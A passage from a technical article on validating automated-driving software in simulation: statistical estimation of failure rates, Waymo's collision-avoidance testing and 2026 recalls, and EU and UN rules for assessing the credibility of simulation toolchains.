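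The search found failures, such as the car leaving the road, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the simulations that a complete grid required. However, Awasthi and colleagues had run the grid first, so they could stop searching once the program had found a failure in every dangerous region the grid had revealed. A team without a grid does not know how many such regions exist. The paper's statistical model also assumes that the score changes smoothly from one scenario to the next. That is plausible for a planner but less so for a learned detector, which may suddenly miss a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind her.

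Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train simulated road users to provoke failures. Awasthi and colleagues object that this training has to start again whenever the driving function changes, and that without suitable constraints it can produce physically implausible failures.

The share of failures in a search mostly reflects how well the search finds them. Borg and colleagues' search in PreScan ended with a safety violation in 229 of 400 scenarios, but this does not mean that the warning system fails in 57% of its encounters with pedestrians. Comparing two software versions can mislead too, because the search may find fewer failures in the new version after getting stuck in a harmless region of the scenario space.

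### Estimating how often failures occur

To estimate a failure rate, the team needs to know how likely each scenario is in traffic. Let f(x) be the probability density of scenario x in the ODD, and let I(x) be 1 if the function fails in x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

p = ∫ I(x)·f(x) dx.

The simplest method is to draw scenarios from the distribution f and count the failures. Estimating the failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs. If the function fails in one encounter out of a million, the team has to simulate about 100 million encounters, nearly all of them uneventful.

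Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous ones are more common. It then corrects for the exaggeration:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If q makes a scenario 500 times as common as it is in traffic, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q includes every scenario in which the function can fail.

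Suppose a pedestrian steps out a short distance ahead in one encounter out of 1,000, and the function fails in 10% of these encounters and in no others. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 runs drawn from f contain one failure on average. If q makes half of the runs short-distance encounters, 10,000 runs drawn from q contain about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 4%. Reaching the same precision with runs drawn from f would take more than five million runs.

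The method works this well only if the team knows which conditions cause failures. Suppose low sun also occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 and causes a failure in 10% of them, but q includes it in only one run out of 100,000. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. In about 99 out of 100 campaigns, no low-sun failure occurs, and the team reports 1 in 10,000 with an apparent error of 4%. In the remaining campaign, a single failure with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100. A failure search may reveal the low-sun problem before the team chooses q.

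Early applications dealt with single manoeuvres such as lane changes, and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) cites several of them. A long drive in traffic is harder because every vehicle makes many decisions, and the weight of the drive is the product of the weights of all the decisions the tester has altered. If 1,000 decisions each have a weight that typically varies by 10% around 1, the variance of the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000, and a few drives determine most of the estimate. If the tester alters only three decisions, the variance is 0.03.

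In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) use a simulation in which the other vehicles mostly drive as they would in natural traffic. Training determines when these vehicles carry out an adversarial manoeuvre, and which one. Feng and colleagues say that demonstrating safety in unaltered simulated traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. They report that their sparse changes reduce this distance significantly without biasing the safety estimate.

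### Three errors in a simulated failure rate

An estimate without bias in this sense is right on average for the simulated car in the simulated traffic. It can still be wrong for the road. Let s(x) and r(x) be the probabilities that the function fails in scenario x in the simulator and in reality. Let f be the real distribution of scenarios and g the one that the team assumed. The difference between the estimate p̂ and the real failure rate ∫ r·f is the sum of three errors:

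| Error | Formula | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | p̂ − ∫ s·g | The team simulated a limited number of scenarios |
| Model bias | ∫ (s − r)·g | The simulated car fails more or less often than the real one in the same scenarios |
| Traffic error | ∫ r·(g − f) | The assumed traffic contains the wrong mix of scenarios |

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 10 takes place at dusk, but the team assumes one in 20. At dusk, the real car fails in 2% of encounters and the simulated car in 1%, because the camera model makes pedestrians too easy to see. Neither fails by day. The real car then fails in 2 out of 1,000 encounters, while the simulated car fails in 0.5 out of 1,000. Of the difference of 1.5, model bias accounts for 0.5 and the wrong assumption about dusk encounters for 1.0.

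With 10,000 runs, the team would typically report 0.5 failures per 1,000 encounters, give or take 0.44 at 95% confidence. With a million runs, the margin shrinks to 0.04. Neither range contains the true rate of 2 per 1,000, and the larger campaign only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Importance sampling does not help, because it only reduces the same sampling error with fewer runs.

Of the other two errors, the traffic error is easier to explore. A team that has stored its runs can change the assumed distribution in the weights and recalculate the estimate without rerunning the simulations. If it assumes that one encounter in ten takes place at dusk, the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. Comparing the estimates shows how sensitive the result is to the assumption, though only more recordings can show which assumption is right. To correct the model bias, the team needs real tests.

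### Combining real and simulated drives

When *Sim2Val* corrects the average of real drives, the simulated result serves as what statisticians call a control variate. The saving depends on the number of simulated drives as well as on the correlation. With n real drives, each paired with a simulation, and k further simulated drives, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²·k/(k + n))

times the variance from the n real drives alone, where ρ is again the correlation between real and simulated results. With plentiful simulation, this is the familiar factor 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, so 360 real drives are as informative as 1,000 would be without simulation, a saving of 64%. With five extra simulated drives per pair, the saving is smaller:

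| Correlation ρ | Real drives needed, unlimited simulation | Real drives needed, five extra simulated drives per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.995 | 1% | 18% |

The last row corresponds roughly to NVIDIA's best result. At junctions, the researchers estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 pairs and 781 further simulated drives. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. The correlation was 0.995, so the number of simulated drives limited the saving more than the simulator's quality did. The correlation is probably this high partly because the simulator reconstructs scenes from the recorded drives, and the closest distance depends heavily on where the other vehicles were.

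In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the control variate hardly changed the variance. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

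For pass-or-fail results, the saving depends on how often the same tests fail in both settings. If failures are rare, ρ² is approximately

(share of real failures that also fail in simulation) × (share of simulated failures that also fail in reality).

If a simulator reproduces two thirds of the real failures and half of its simulated failures are false alarms, plentiful simulation reduces the number of real drives needed by 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. For a car that fails once in 10,000 drives, estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million real drives without simulation and about 670,000 with it. A team with only 1,000 pairs of real and simulated drives has a 90% chance of seeing no real failure, in which case the formula gives a failure rate of zero regardless of the simulation results.

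A quantity like the closest distance avoids this problem because it varies from drive to drive, but its average is a poor guide to collisions. A car that usually keeps ten metres away from other vehicles may still hit one in 10,000 of them. *Sim2Val* lists the restriction to averages as a limitation and leaves rare extreme outcomes to future work.

The method also assumes that all drives, real and simulated, are random samples of the same traffic. Outside the validated range of the simulation models, this assumption can hide a large error. Suppose all pairs come from dry roads, where the closest distance averages ten metres in both settings. Half of the additional simulated drives take place in rain, where the distance would fall to six metres in reality but stays at ten in the simulator. The formula gives ten metres for the mix of dry and rainy drives, while the true average is eight. Even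 a perfect correlation among the dry-road pairs would not reveal this error, so the team would need some pairs in rain.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software in conflicts that another road user starts and that require an urgent evasive manoeuvre, such as when a driver runs a red light at high speed. The tests are not meant to estimate a failure rate. Waymo carries them out before its cars begin to drive without a human behind the wheel. It takes the scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test drives, and experts who know the system and its ODD.

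Waymo has to finish testing a new software version within several weeks, so it runs most of the tests in simulation. For many scenarios, it first stages the conflict on a test track and records the sensor data, then builds simulations from the recordings so that the new software receives data with the noise of real sensors. Where a conflict is hard to stage, Waymo increasingly generates the sensor data with a model. It checks the simulated results with further runs on the test track.

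Waymo decides whether the software passes by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the conflict. No real driver is always this attentive. The model also has an advantage over people because Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that another road user had initiated, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. If a pedestrian steps out so late that even the modelled driver would hit her, a collision does not by itself make the software worse than the benchmark.

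Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user. The software has to do at least about as well as the model in these groups, but it doesn't have to do so in every scenario. A single overall score could hide poor results with cyclists behind good results with cars.

Kusano and colleagues do not assign a frequency to any scenario. They say they aim for a representative set of conflicts, not an overall crash rate. This protects the result from the traffic error, but a pass then supports only the narrower claim that the software handles the selected conflicts about as well as an attentive human. The tests do not show how often the software will meet those conflicts or what it does outside them. Waymo tests sensor failures by other methods, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents collision avoidance as one of several scenario-based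 programmes.

According to Kusano and colleagues, more than ten years of road testing have helped the scenario collection converge on a representative set for a given ODD. In 2022, that ODD covered city streets but not freeways. Each extension of the ODD adds situations for which the collection has not had time to converge.

### Construction zones and flooded roads

In 2026, Waymo issued several recalls over situations that its cars had handled wrongly on public roads. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 driving systems. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It identified the water as possibly impassable, but only slowed down and drove on.

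A recall over freeway construction zones followed in June. Waymo gives dates for 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated all 3,871 affected systems by the end of June and resumed freeway driving.

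*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight similar events between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

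Waymo does not mention simulation when it describes the defect in either the April or the June recall. The cause could equally have been a missing scenario or a test with an unsuitable pass criterion. A car that drives through an empty closed lane hits nothing, so a test that checks only for collisions would pass it. In April, the car detected the water but then made the wrong decision, so a detector test with images of flooded roads would also have passed it. Floods and rows of cones are not surprising actions by other road users, so both fall outside the collision-avoidance programme as Kusano and colleagues describe it, although Waymo may cover them elsewhere.

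The 13 events in the June filing occurred on only three days, which is a further problem for estimates of risk. All cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the events are not independent, and a single situation missing from the test set can lead to many failures within hours. For the same reason, a few months without such events provide little evidence about how the cars will handle closures with a different layout.

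After such an event, engineers can reconstruct it from the car's recordings, add it to the test set and vary it. Even if the driving function passes 300 independent variations, its failure rate could be as high as 1%, so a fleet that meets 1,000 such closures a day could enter up to ten closed lanes daily. And if the variations all resemble the original event, engineers can't rely on the results for other layouts.

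In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises Waymo for relying on quick fixes and counts three that were followed by further incidents, involving floods, school buses and construction zones. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a school bus moved off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the software update meant to fix this failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had installed the update. This is evidence that the checks before the update were inadequate, whatever mixture of simulation and road testing they involved.

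When a team cannot show that its software handles a situation, it can remove the situation from the ODD. Waymo did this on the day of the flood by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. The restriction took effect without new driving software, but it protects passengers only where the forecast and the map show the danger before the car arrives.

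## Standards and approval rules for judging a simulation toolchain

Waymo decides for itself when a software release has passed enough simulated tests, but a carmaker seeking approval for an automated vehicle in the European Union has to convince a public authority. The authority's staff did not build the simulator and can watch only a few of its runs. Regulators therefore ask for a credibility assessment, in which the manufacturer shows how far its toolchain's results can support a stated purpose.

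*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out such an assessment in detail. It applies to the ADS of fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, travel between fixed hubs or park themselves, like DENSO's system. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Under the original text, an approval may not rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests where they fit the ODD. These tests include a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h and a drive on public roads past roadworks with signs and cones.

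### Purpose, records and staff

Suppose a carmaker wants to use simulated braking tests as evidence for a shuttle that drives through one town at up to 50 km/h. The carmaker first describes the complete toolchain, the objective of the tests and the assumptions behind each model. It has to explain how detailed the models need to be and why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for this objective. It also lists the scenarios for comparing the toolchain with reality, including their parameter limits.

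The assessment should end by defining an envelope, the set of conditions in which simulated results count as evidence. If the team has compared its camera model with recordings only in daylight, dusk lies outside the envelope. In one clause, however, the European Commission asks for enough validation scenarios to show that the toolchain would behave no differently in situations the team has not validated. This is hard to reconcile with an envelope, because daylight comparisons cannot show how the toolchain behaves at dusk, however many the team makes.

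The team decides how much scrutiny a model needs by considering how severely an error could harm people and how strongly the simulated results influence the ADS. This approach is derived from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. A model then needs the full assessment, needs it only if the assessor asks for it, or needs none. The shuttle's camera model clearly needs the full assessment, while a model of the dashboard display may need none.

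The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for the approval and be able to trace each result to its version and set-up, because a correction can invalidate earlier comparisons. In the braking example with two cancelling errors, correcting only the brake model turned a right verdict into a wrong one. With a version record, an assessor can see which paired tests the team ran before the correction.

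For models with random elements, the team must state how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. Amini and colleagues' set-ups would probably have failed the second requirement, since CARLA and BeamNG gave different verdicts for the same test even with all controllable randomness removed.

A separate record covers the data behind the simulation models. It describes the measurements used for validation, shows that they cover the functions the toolchain simulates, and documents how the team calibrated the models. The team must also consider how noise, gaps and sensor errors in these data affect the models' parameters.

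The manufacturer must show why the people who validate the toolchain and the people who use it can be trusted. An engineer who does not know that the camera model is valid only by day could run 10,000 tests at dusk and report all the results. The manufacturer can use ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, as the basis for showing competence. One sentence on the authority's role could mean either that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its staff or that it must not simply adopt that judgement.

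### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification shows whether the toolchain solves its own equations correctly. Suppose the vehicle model computes the car's motion in steps of h seconds and applies the speed at the start of each step to the whole step. The computed braking distance is then

v²/(2a) + v·h/2

instead of v²/(2a). At 50 km/h and with steps of 0.1 seconds, the simulated car needs 0.7 metres too much. If the program uses the speed at the end of each step, the car needs 0.7 metres too little. With detection at 17 metres, the true margin is only 0.8 metres, so this purely numerical error is almost as large as the margin. To find it, the team can halve the steps repeatedly and watch how the result changes. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error shrinks to 7 centimetres.

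The regulation also counts sensitivity analysis as verification. The team changes one input at a time to find out which inputs affect the result most. In the braking test, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, and a deceleration of 7 instead of 8 m/s² adds 1.7 metres. Delay and deceleration therefore need careful calibration.

For validation, the manufacturer chooses what to compare with reality, such as the detection rate, the car's speed or the moment it begins to brake. It also chooses a statistical measure of agreement and a threshold, and the European Commission sets no minimum threshold. The comparison may cover single models, the sensor or vehicle models together with the simulated surroundings, or the integrated system, and one of these can be enough. A manufacturer could therefore meet the wording of the rules without comparing the complete toolchain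 with a real car.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty of the result. The team estimates how uncertain the inputs, the model parameters and the structure of the models are, then works out the combined effect on the output. It has to add safety margins accordingly. In the braking test, the margin is

m = s − v·t − v²/(2a),

where s is the distance at detection. For small, independent errors with standard deviations σₛ, σₜ and σₐ, the standard deviation of the margin is

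σₘ = √(σₛ² + (v·σₜ)² + (v²·σₐ/(2a²))²).

Suppose the team's measurements give 1.5 metres for the detection distance, 0.03 seconds for the delay and 0.4 m/s² for the deceleration. The three terms under the root are then 1.5², 0.42² and 0.60², and σₘ is 1.7 metres. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the simulated car must stop at least 2.7 metres before the pedestrian for the team to be 95% confident that the real car would also stop in time. The test with detection at 25 metres meets this condition with a margin of 8.8 metres, but the one at 17 metres does not. A perfect brake model would reduce σₘ only to 1.6 metres, so the team should improve the camera model first.

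The calculation includes only errors that someone has measured or estimated. If the 1.5 metres come from daylight recordings and the real detector finds the pedestrian 10 metres later at dusk, the calculated margin of 8.8 metres still looks safe. The regulation offers some protection because it calls for a numerical estimate of the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, for instance by comparing different kinds of model. A second camera model may reveal the problem at dusk if it does not have the same error.

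### The handbook and the assessor's checks

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook", delivers it with the matching release of the toolchain and keeps it up to date while the toolchain is in use. The authority examines the handbook and may, but need not, carry out physical tests to check the complete toolchain. The manufacturer may reuse results from earlier assessments, which saves work but is risky if the team has since retrained the detector.

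The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance for these assessments. *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026), from the British industry association TechWorks, explains what to document for a single sensor model within its simulator. TechWorks expects similar documents for all other parts of the toolchain, so a complete handbook for a car with cameras, lidar and radar would contain a separate set of documents for each sensor model, for the vehicle model and for the traffic model.

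Reporting during operation provides a later check. The manufacturer must report critical events, such as injury accidents, without delay, and must show each year that the ADS performs consistently with the assessment made before approval. If the shuttle begins to brake late for pedestrians at dusk, the reports can show that the envelope was too wide, but only after the shuttle has started carrying passengers.

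Driver assistance has similar rules. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that control steering and speed for long periods while the driver remains responsible. Annex 4 specifies physical tests, and Annex 5 sets out principles for assessing the credibility of the toolchain. The title of Annex 5 differs from that of the EU's rules for automated vehicles only in the type of system it names. Manufacturers therefore still have to show that their simulations are credible, even when the driver is responsible.

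### The legal status of Regulation 185 and GTR 26

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two have the same technical basis and apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. At Level 3, a car may drive itself on a motorway while the driver looks away, but the driver must take over when prompted.

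Two regulations exist because countries have joined different treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Regulation 185 would extend this to automated vehicles. Countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, agree on technical rules and then write them into their own laws.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except for parties that have objected or announced that they will not apply it from that day. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, already states in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that the regulation takes effect in January 2027. This assumes that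 too few parties will object to block it.

GTR 26 has been in the UN's register of global regulations since 24 June 2026. The minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United States and six others voted for it, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Carmakers do not have to follow it until a country makes it law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start bringing all or part of a GTR into its national rules. A party that cannot do so after following its national process gives the forum its reasons in writing. China has prepared a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

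### Simulation, coverage and the safety case

Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both regulations as relying less on strict test methods and pass criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, this argument must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human.

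The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the GTR proposed in June 2026 added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Under the earlier draft, as Elliot London describes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, manufacturers also had to state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain differences between simulated and real results. The draft prescribes no level of accuracy and calls for quality in proportion to the risk.

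London works for rFpro, which sells a driving simulator. His title is premature, because Regulation 185 is not in force and GTR 26 depends on national law. But the requirements he lists closely resemble the EU's, so a manufacturer that has written a simulation handbook for Europe should be able to reuse much of it.

The rules on coverage go further than the EU's credibility assessment. The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes from Regulation 185 require the safety case to explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios to cover the ODD and its boundaries, and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the claim of reasonable coverage. The scenarios must include normal traffic, critical situations and system failures. Assessors judge simulation, track tests and road tests together, so a team that does not trust its rain model can use track tests to cover rain instead.

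None of the quoted paragraphs gives a target. One manufacturer could aim to test the shuttle in every pair of ODD conditions, and another could aim for scenarios that represent 99% of recorded encounters. Both could call the result reasonable, although the first set might not include a child at night in rain and the second might not include a closed lane. An assessor has to judge whether the chosen measure fits the claim. Foretellix also writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes do not support this, since road testing is one of the three sources of evidence, but they do imply that a mileage total cannot replace a description of the situations driven in.

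Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft that would allow these tests to be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Assessors could then try many more scenarios than on a track. But if they use the manufacturer's simulator, any error in its camera model will also affect the confirming tests. These tests can reveal that the manufacturer chose overly favourable scenarios, but detecting an error in the simulator itself requires a physical test.

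A guidance document will explain the regulations with examples, and its draft covers the credibility of simulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). The UN forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, and the United Kingdom and the European Commission have based a proposal on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the subject left several questions open, including levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications that authorities themselves need. These questions matter just as much for automated driving. For example, the shuttle's calculated margin of 2.7 metres depends on the team's choice of 95% confidence,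 and another team could choose 80% and need only half that margin.

### ISO/PAS 34506

The EU's rules let the manufacturer choose which parts of the toolchain to compare with reality. ISO/PAS 34506 focuses on the toolchain as a whole and sets out criteria and procedures that developers, testing organisations and regulators can use to assess a virtual test environment. These apply to open-loop and closed-loop tests, from model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop setups to benches with real control units and cars.

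The document doesn't cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the evaluation of the ADS. A positive assessment would therefore support the claim that the shuttle's test environment is suitable for its purpose, but the team would still need separate evidence that the camera model renders pedestrians at dusk correctly. ISO 34505 covers some of what the document leaves out, namely scenarios and test cases. The team has to combine the results itself, because two parts can each pass their own assessment and still have an error in the connection between them.

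### Credible parts and a credible assembly

In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can yet derive the credibility of an assembled simulation from that of its models, partly because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable one. They work at the French research institute IRT SystemX, the carmakers Renault and Stellantis, and two suppliers. They reviewed five schemes, including a NASA standard, the EU regulation and a questionnaire from their own institute, and found that all five were designed for single models.

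The braking test shows how this can happen. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian at 18.2 metres in simulation, so that the car stops 2 metres before her. The team has accepted each model because its error stays within a tolerance:

| Difference between the real car and the simulated one | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| The detector finds the pedestrian 1 metre later | 1.0 m |
| The brakes achieve 7.5 m/s² instead of 8 | 0.8 m |
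| The delay is 0.35 seconds instead of 0.3 | 0.7 m |
| All three together | 2.5 m |

The real car still stops in time with any one or two of these errors, but with all three it hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h.

Some errors appear only when components are connected. A vehicle model without suspension may predict stopping distances accurately, but images from a camera model connected to it will not reflect the dip of the car's nose under braking. Data transfer causes other problems. Borg and colleagues, for example, lost messages between Pro-SiVIC and their warning system, a loss that checking the camera or vehicle model alone would not have revealed.

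The criticism only partly applies to the EU regulation, which requires manufacturers to carry all uncertainties through the complete toolchain and lists the integrated system among the things they may validate. In the example, adding up the three tolerances would have shown that a 2-metre margin was too small. But the regulation does not specify how to carry an uncertainty through a neural network, whose output can change abruptly. Manufacturers can also satisfy its wording by validating only individual models, so the gap that Barbedienne and colleagues describe remains in practice.

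They propose to examine how strongly each model influences the result that matters for the decision. Existing methods vary one parameter at a time or many together, and their costs differ widely. For a toolchain with p parameters, the table shows the number of runs and the computing time for p = 20, at the 5.6 minutes per run that Amini and colleagues measured for Pylot:

| Method | Runs | Runs for 20 parameters | Time |
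|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes around one starting point | p + 1 | 21 | 2 hours |
| Morris method, from r = 10 random starting points | r(p + 1) | 210 | 20 hours |
| Sobol indices, with r = 1,000 samples | about r(p + 2) | 22,000 | 86 days |

The first method can miss thresholds, such as the detection distance below which the car no longer stops in time. The Morris method searches the whole range but only ranks the parameters by influence. Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the result each parameter causes, alone and in combination with others. All three methods measure the influence of parameters, but an engineer deciding whether to buy a better camera model needs to know the influence of the entire model.

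Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest replacing one model at a time with a simpler or deliberately degraded version. Removing a model would leave the next one without input. For the shuttle, the team could replace the camera model with one that lets the detector find pedestrians 5 metres later. If the verdicts stay the same in all scenarios of interest, the camera model does not need to be more accurate for this purpose. If many verdicts change, the team knows to focus on the camera model, but still doesn't know which version is closer to reality. Barbedienne and colleagues present this as an idea and have not tried it on an assembled simulation.

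### Credible for a stated purpose

One reply to the criticism is that a toolchain only needs to be credible for the purpose it is used for. An error of 10 metres in the detection distance makes the toolchain useless for braking tests at 50 km/h at dusk, but makes no difference for the slow valet parking system. For each purpose, the team can run the complete toolchain and the real car through the same sample of scenarios and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the team does not need a theory of how the credibility of the toolchain's parts combines.

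Barbedienne and colleagues accept that validity is limited to particular conditions, and they define credibility as confidence "for a specific purpose". They object that the data for comparing simulations with real measurements are often missing. Early in development there is no vehicle to test, and suppliers may be unable to share their measurements. Carmakers use virtual engineering precisely because they want results at this stage. A team can use early simulations to choose between two braking strategies and repeat the important tests with a prototype later, but it should not present the early results as evidence of safety.

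The team also has to specify the conditions that matter when it states the toolchain's purpose, and it may not know them all. An envelope defined by speed, light and weather would have included SMIRK's construction worker, even though the safety cage often rejected images of that figure. Retraining the detector may change which conditions matter, so a toolchain whose verdicts matched the real car's with the old detector needs at least a few new paired tests with the new one, even if the simulation models have not changed.

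### Evidence from manufacturers and suppliers

The other main objection from Barbedienne and colleagues is that existing schemes rely mostly on what the model's developer reports and offer few ways to check it independently. They see this as a particular weakness when the model comes from a supplier. Suppliers often deliver models in compiled form to protect their know-how. The carmaker can run such a model in its toolchain but cannot inspect the equations or see which effects the supplier left out.

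In the EU, a manufacturer that uses outside models or data must explain why it trusts their quality. It may have little evidence beyond the supplier's own account. London reports, for example, that rFpro has fully validated its fog and lighting against theoretical data, and one of its camera models against both theory and measurements. Agreement with theory shows only that the simulated fog follows the intended equations. Haider and colleagues' lidar model also used a theory of fog, yet its count of false points was off by almost half in a fog chamber. A carmaker that buys simulated fog for camera tests should therefore ask for comparisons with real fog, or make them itself.

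Self-reported evidence can be accurate, and the manufacturer usually knows its toolchain best, but it also has an interest in a favourable result and chooses the metrics, thresholds and validation scenarios. The authority's physical tests are the best protection the EU rules offer. The authority chooses the test parameters, such as the car's speed and the dummy's position, so the manufacturer cannot tune its results to a published list of values. These tests examine the vehicle, but an assessor can also use them to check the toolchain by asking the manufacturer to predict the result in simulation beforehand. If the toolchain predicts that the car will stop 8.8 metres before the dummy and it stops only 0.8 metres before it, the toolchain has correctly predicted that the car would not hit the dummy, but its camera or brake model is still badly wrong.

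### Training data and learned simulators

The credibility assessment in the original EU regulation covers the data behind the simulation models but does not mention the data used to train the driving function. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on that training data. This split is reasonable if the two sets of data are unrelated. However, SMIRK and DENSO's parking system used images from one simulator for both training and testing, and a handbook that describes only the simulator would not show this.

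Learned simulators raise a further difficulty. The European Commission defines a model so broadly, as a description or representation of a system or process, that a world model falls under the definition. But it wrote the requirements with equations and physical parameters in mind:

| Requirement | Tyre model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the modelling assumptions | The team can explain its friction equation | The network took most of its assumptions from recordings |
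| Compare results with exact solutions, where applicable | A car with constant friction has a known stopping distance | A generated street has no exact solution |
| State the uncertainty of critical parameters | Friction lies within a measured range | Single network parameters have no physical meaning |
| Document the data used for validation | A series of braking tests | Drives that the network did not see in training |
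| Repeat random runs exactly | Often no randomness is involved | The team must fix the random seed and control the computing environment |

The requirements on purpose, versions and validation data still work for a world model, and the requirement for exact repetition helps in investigating cases such as a pedestrian who fades out of the video. To estimate the uncertainty of the results, a team could train the world model several times on different parts of the recordings and compare the verdicts. This would show the effect of limited data, but a situation missing from all the recordings would be missing from every version of the model.

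The assessment does not cover whether the simulator and the driving function were trained on the same recordings, although shared gaps in the data can hide the failures that the tests should find. An assessor would need lists of the recorded drives used for each, and some physical tests in situations that are rare in both. The UN forum expects a reference document on AI in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, manufacturers that use learned simulators will have to address the overlap in their own safety cases.
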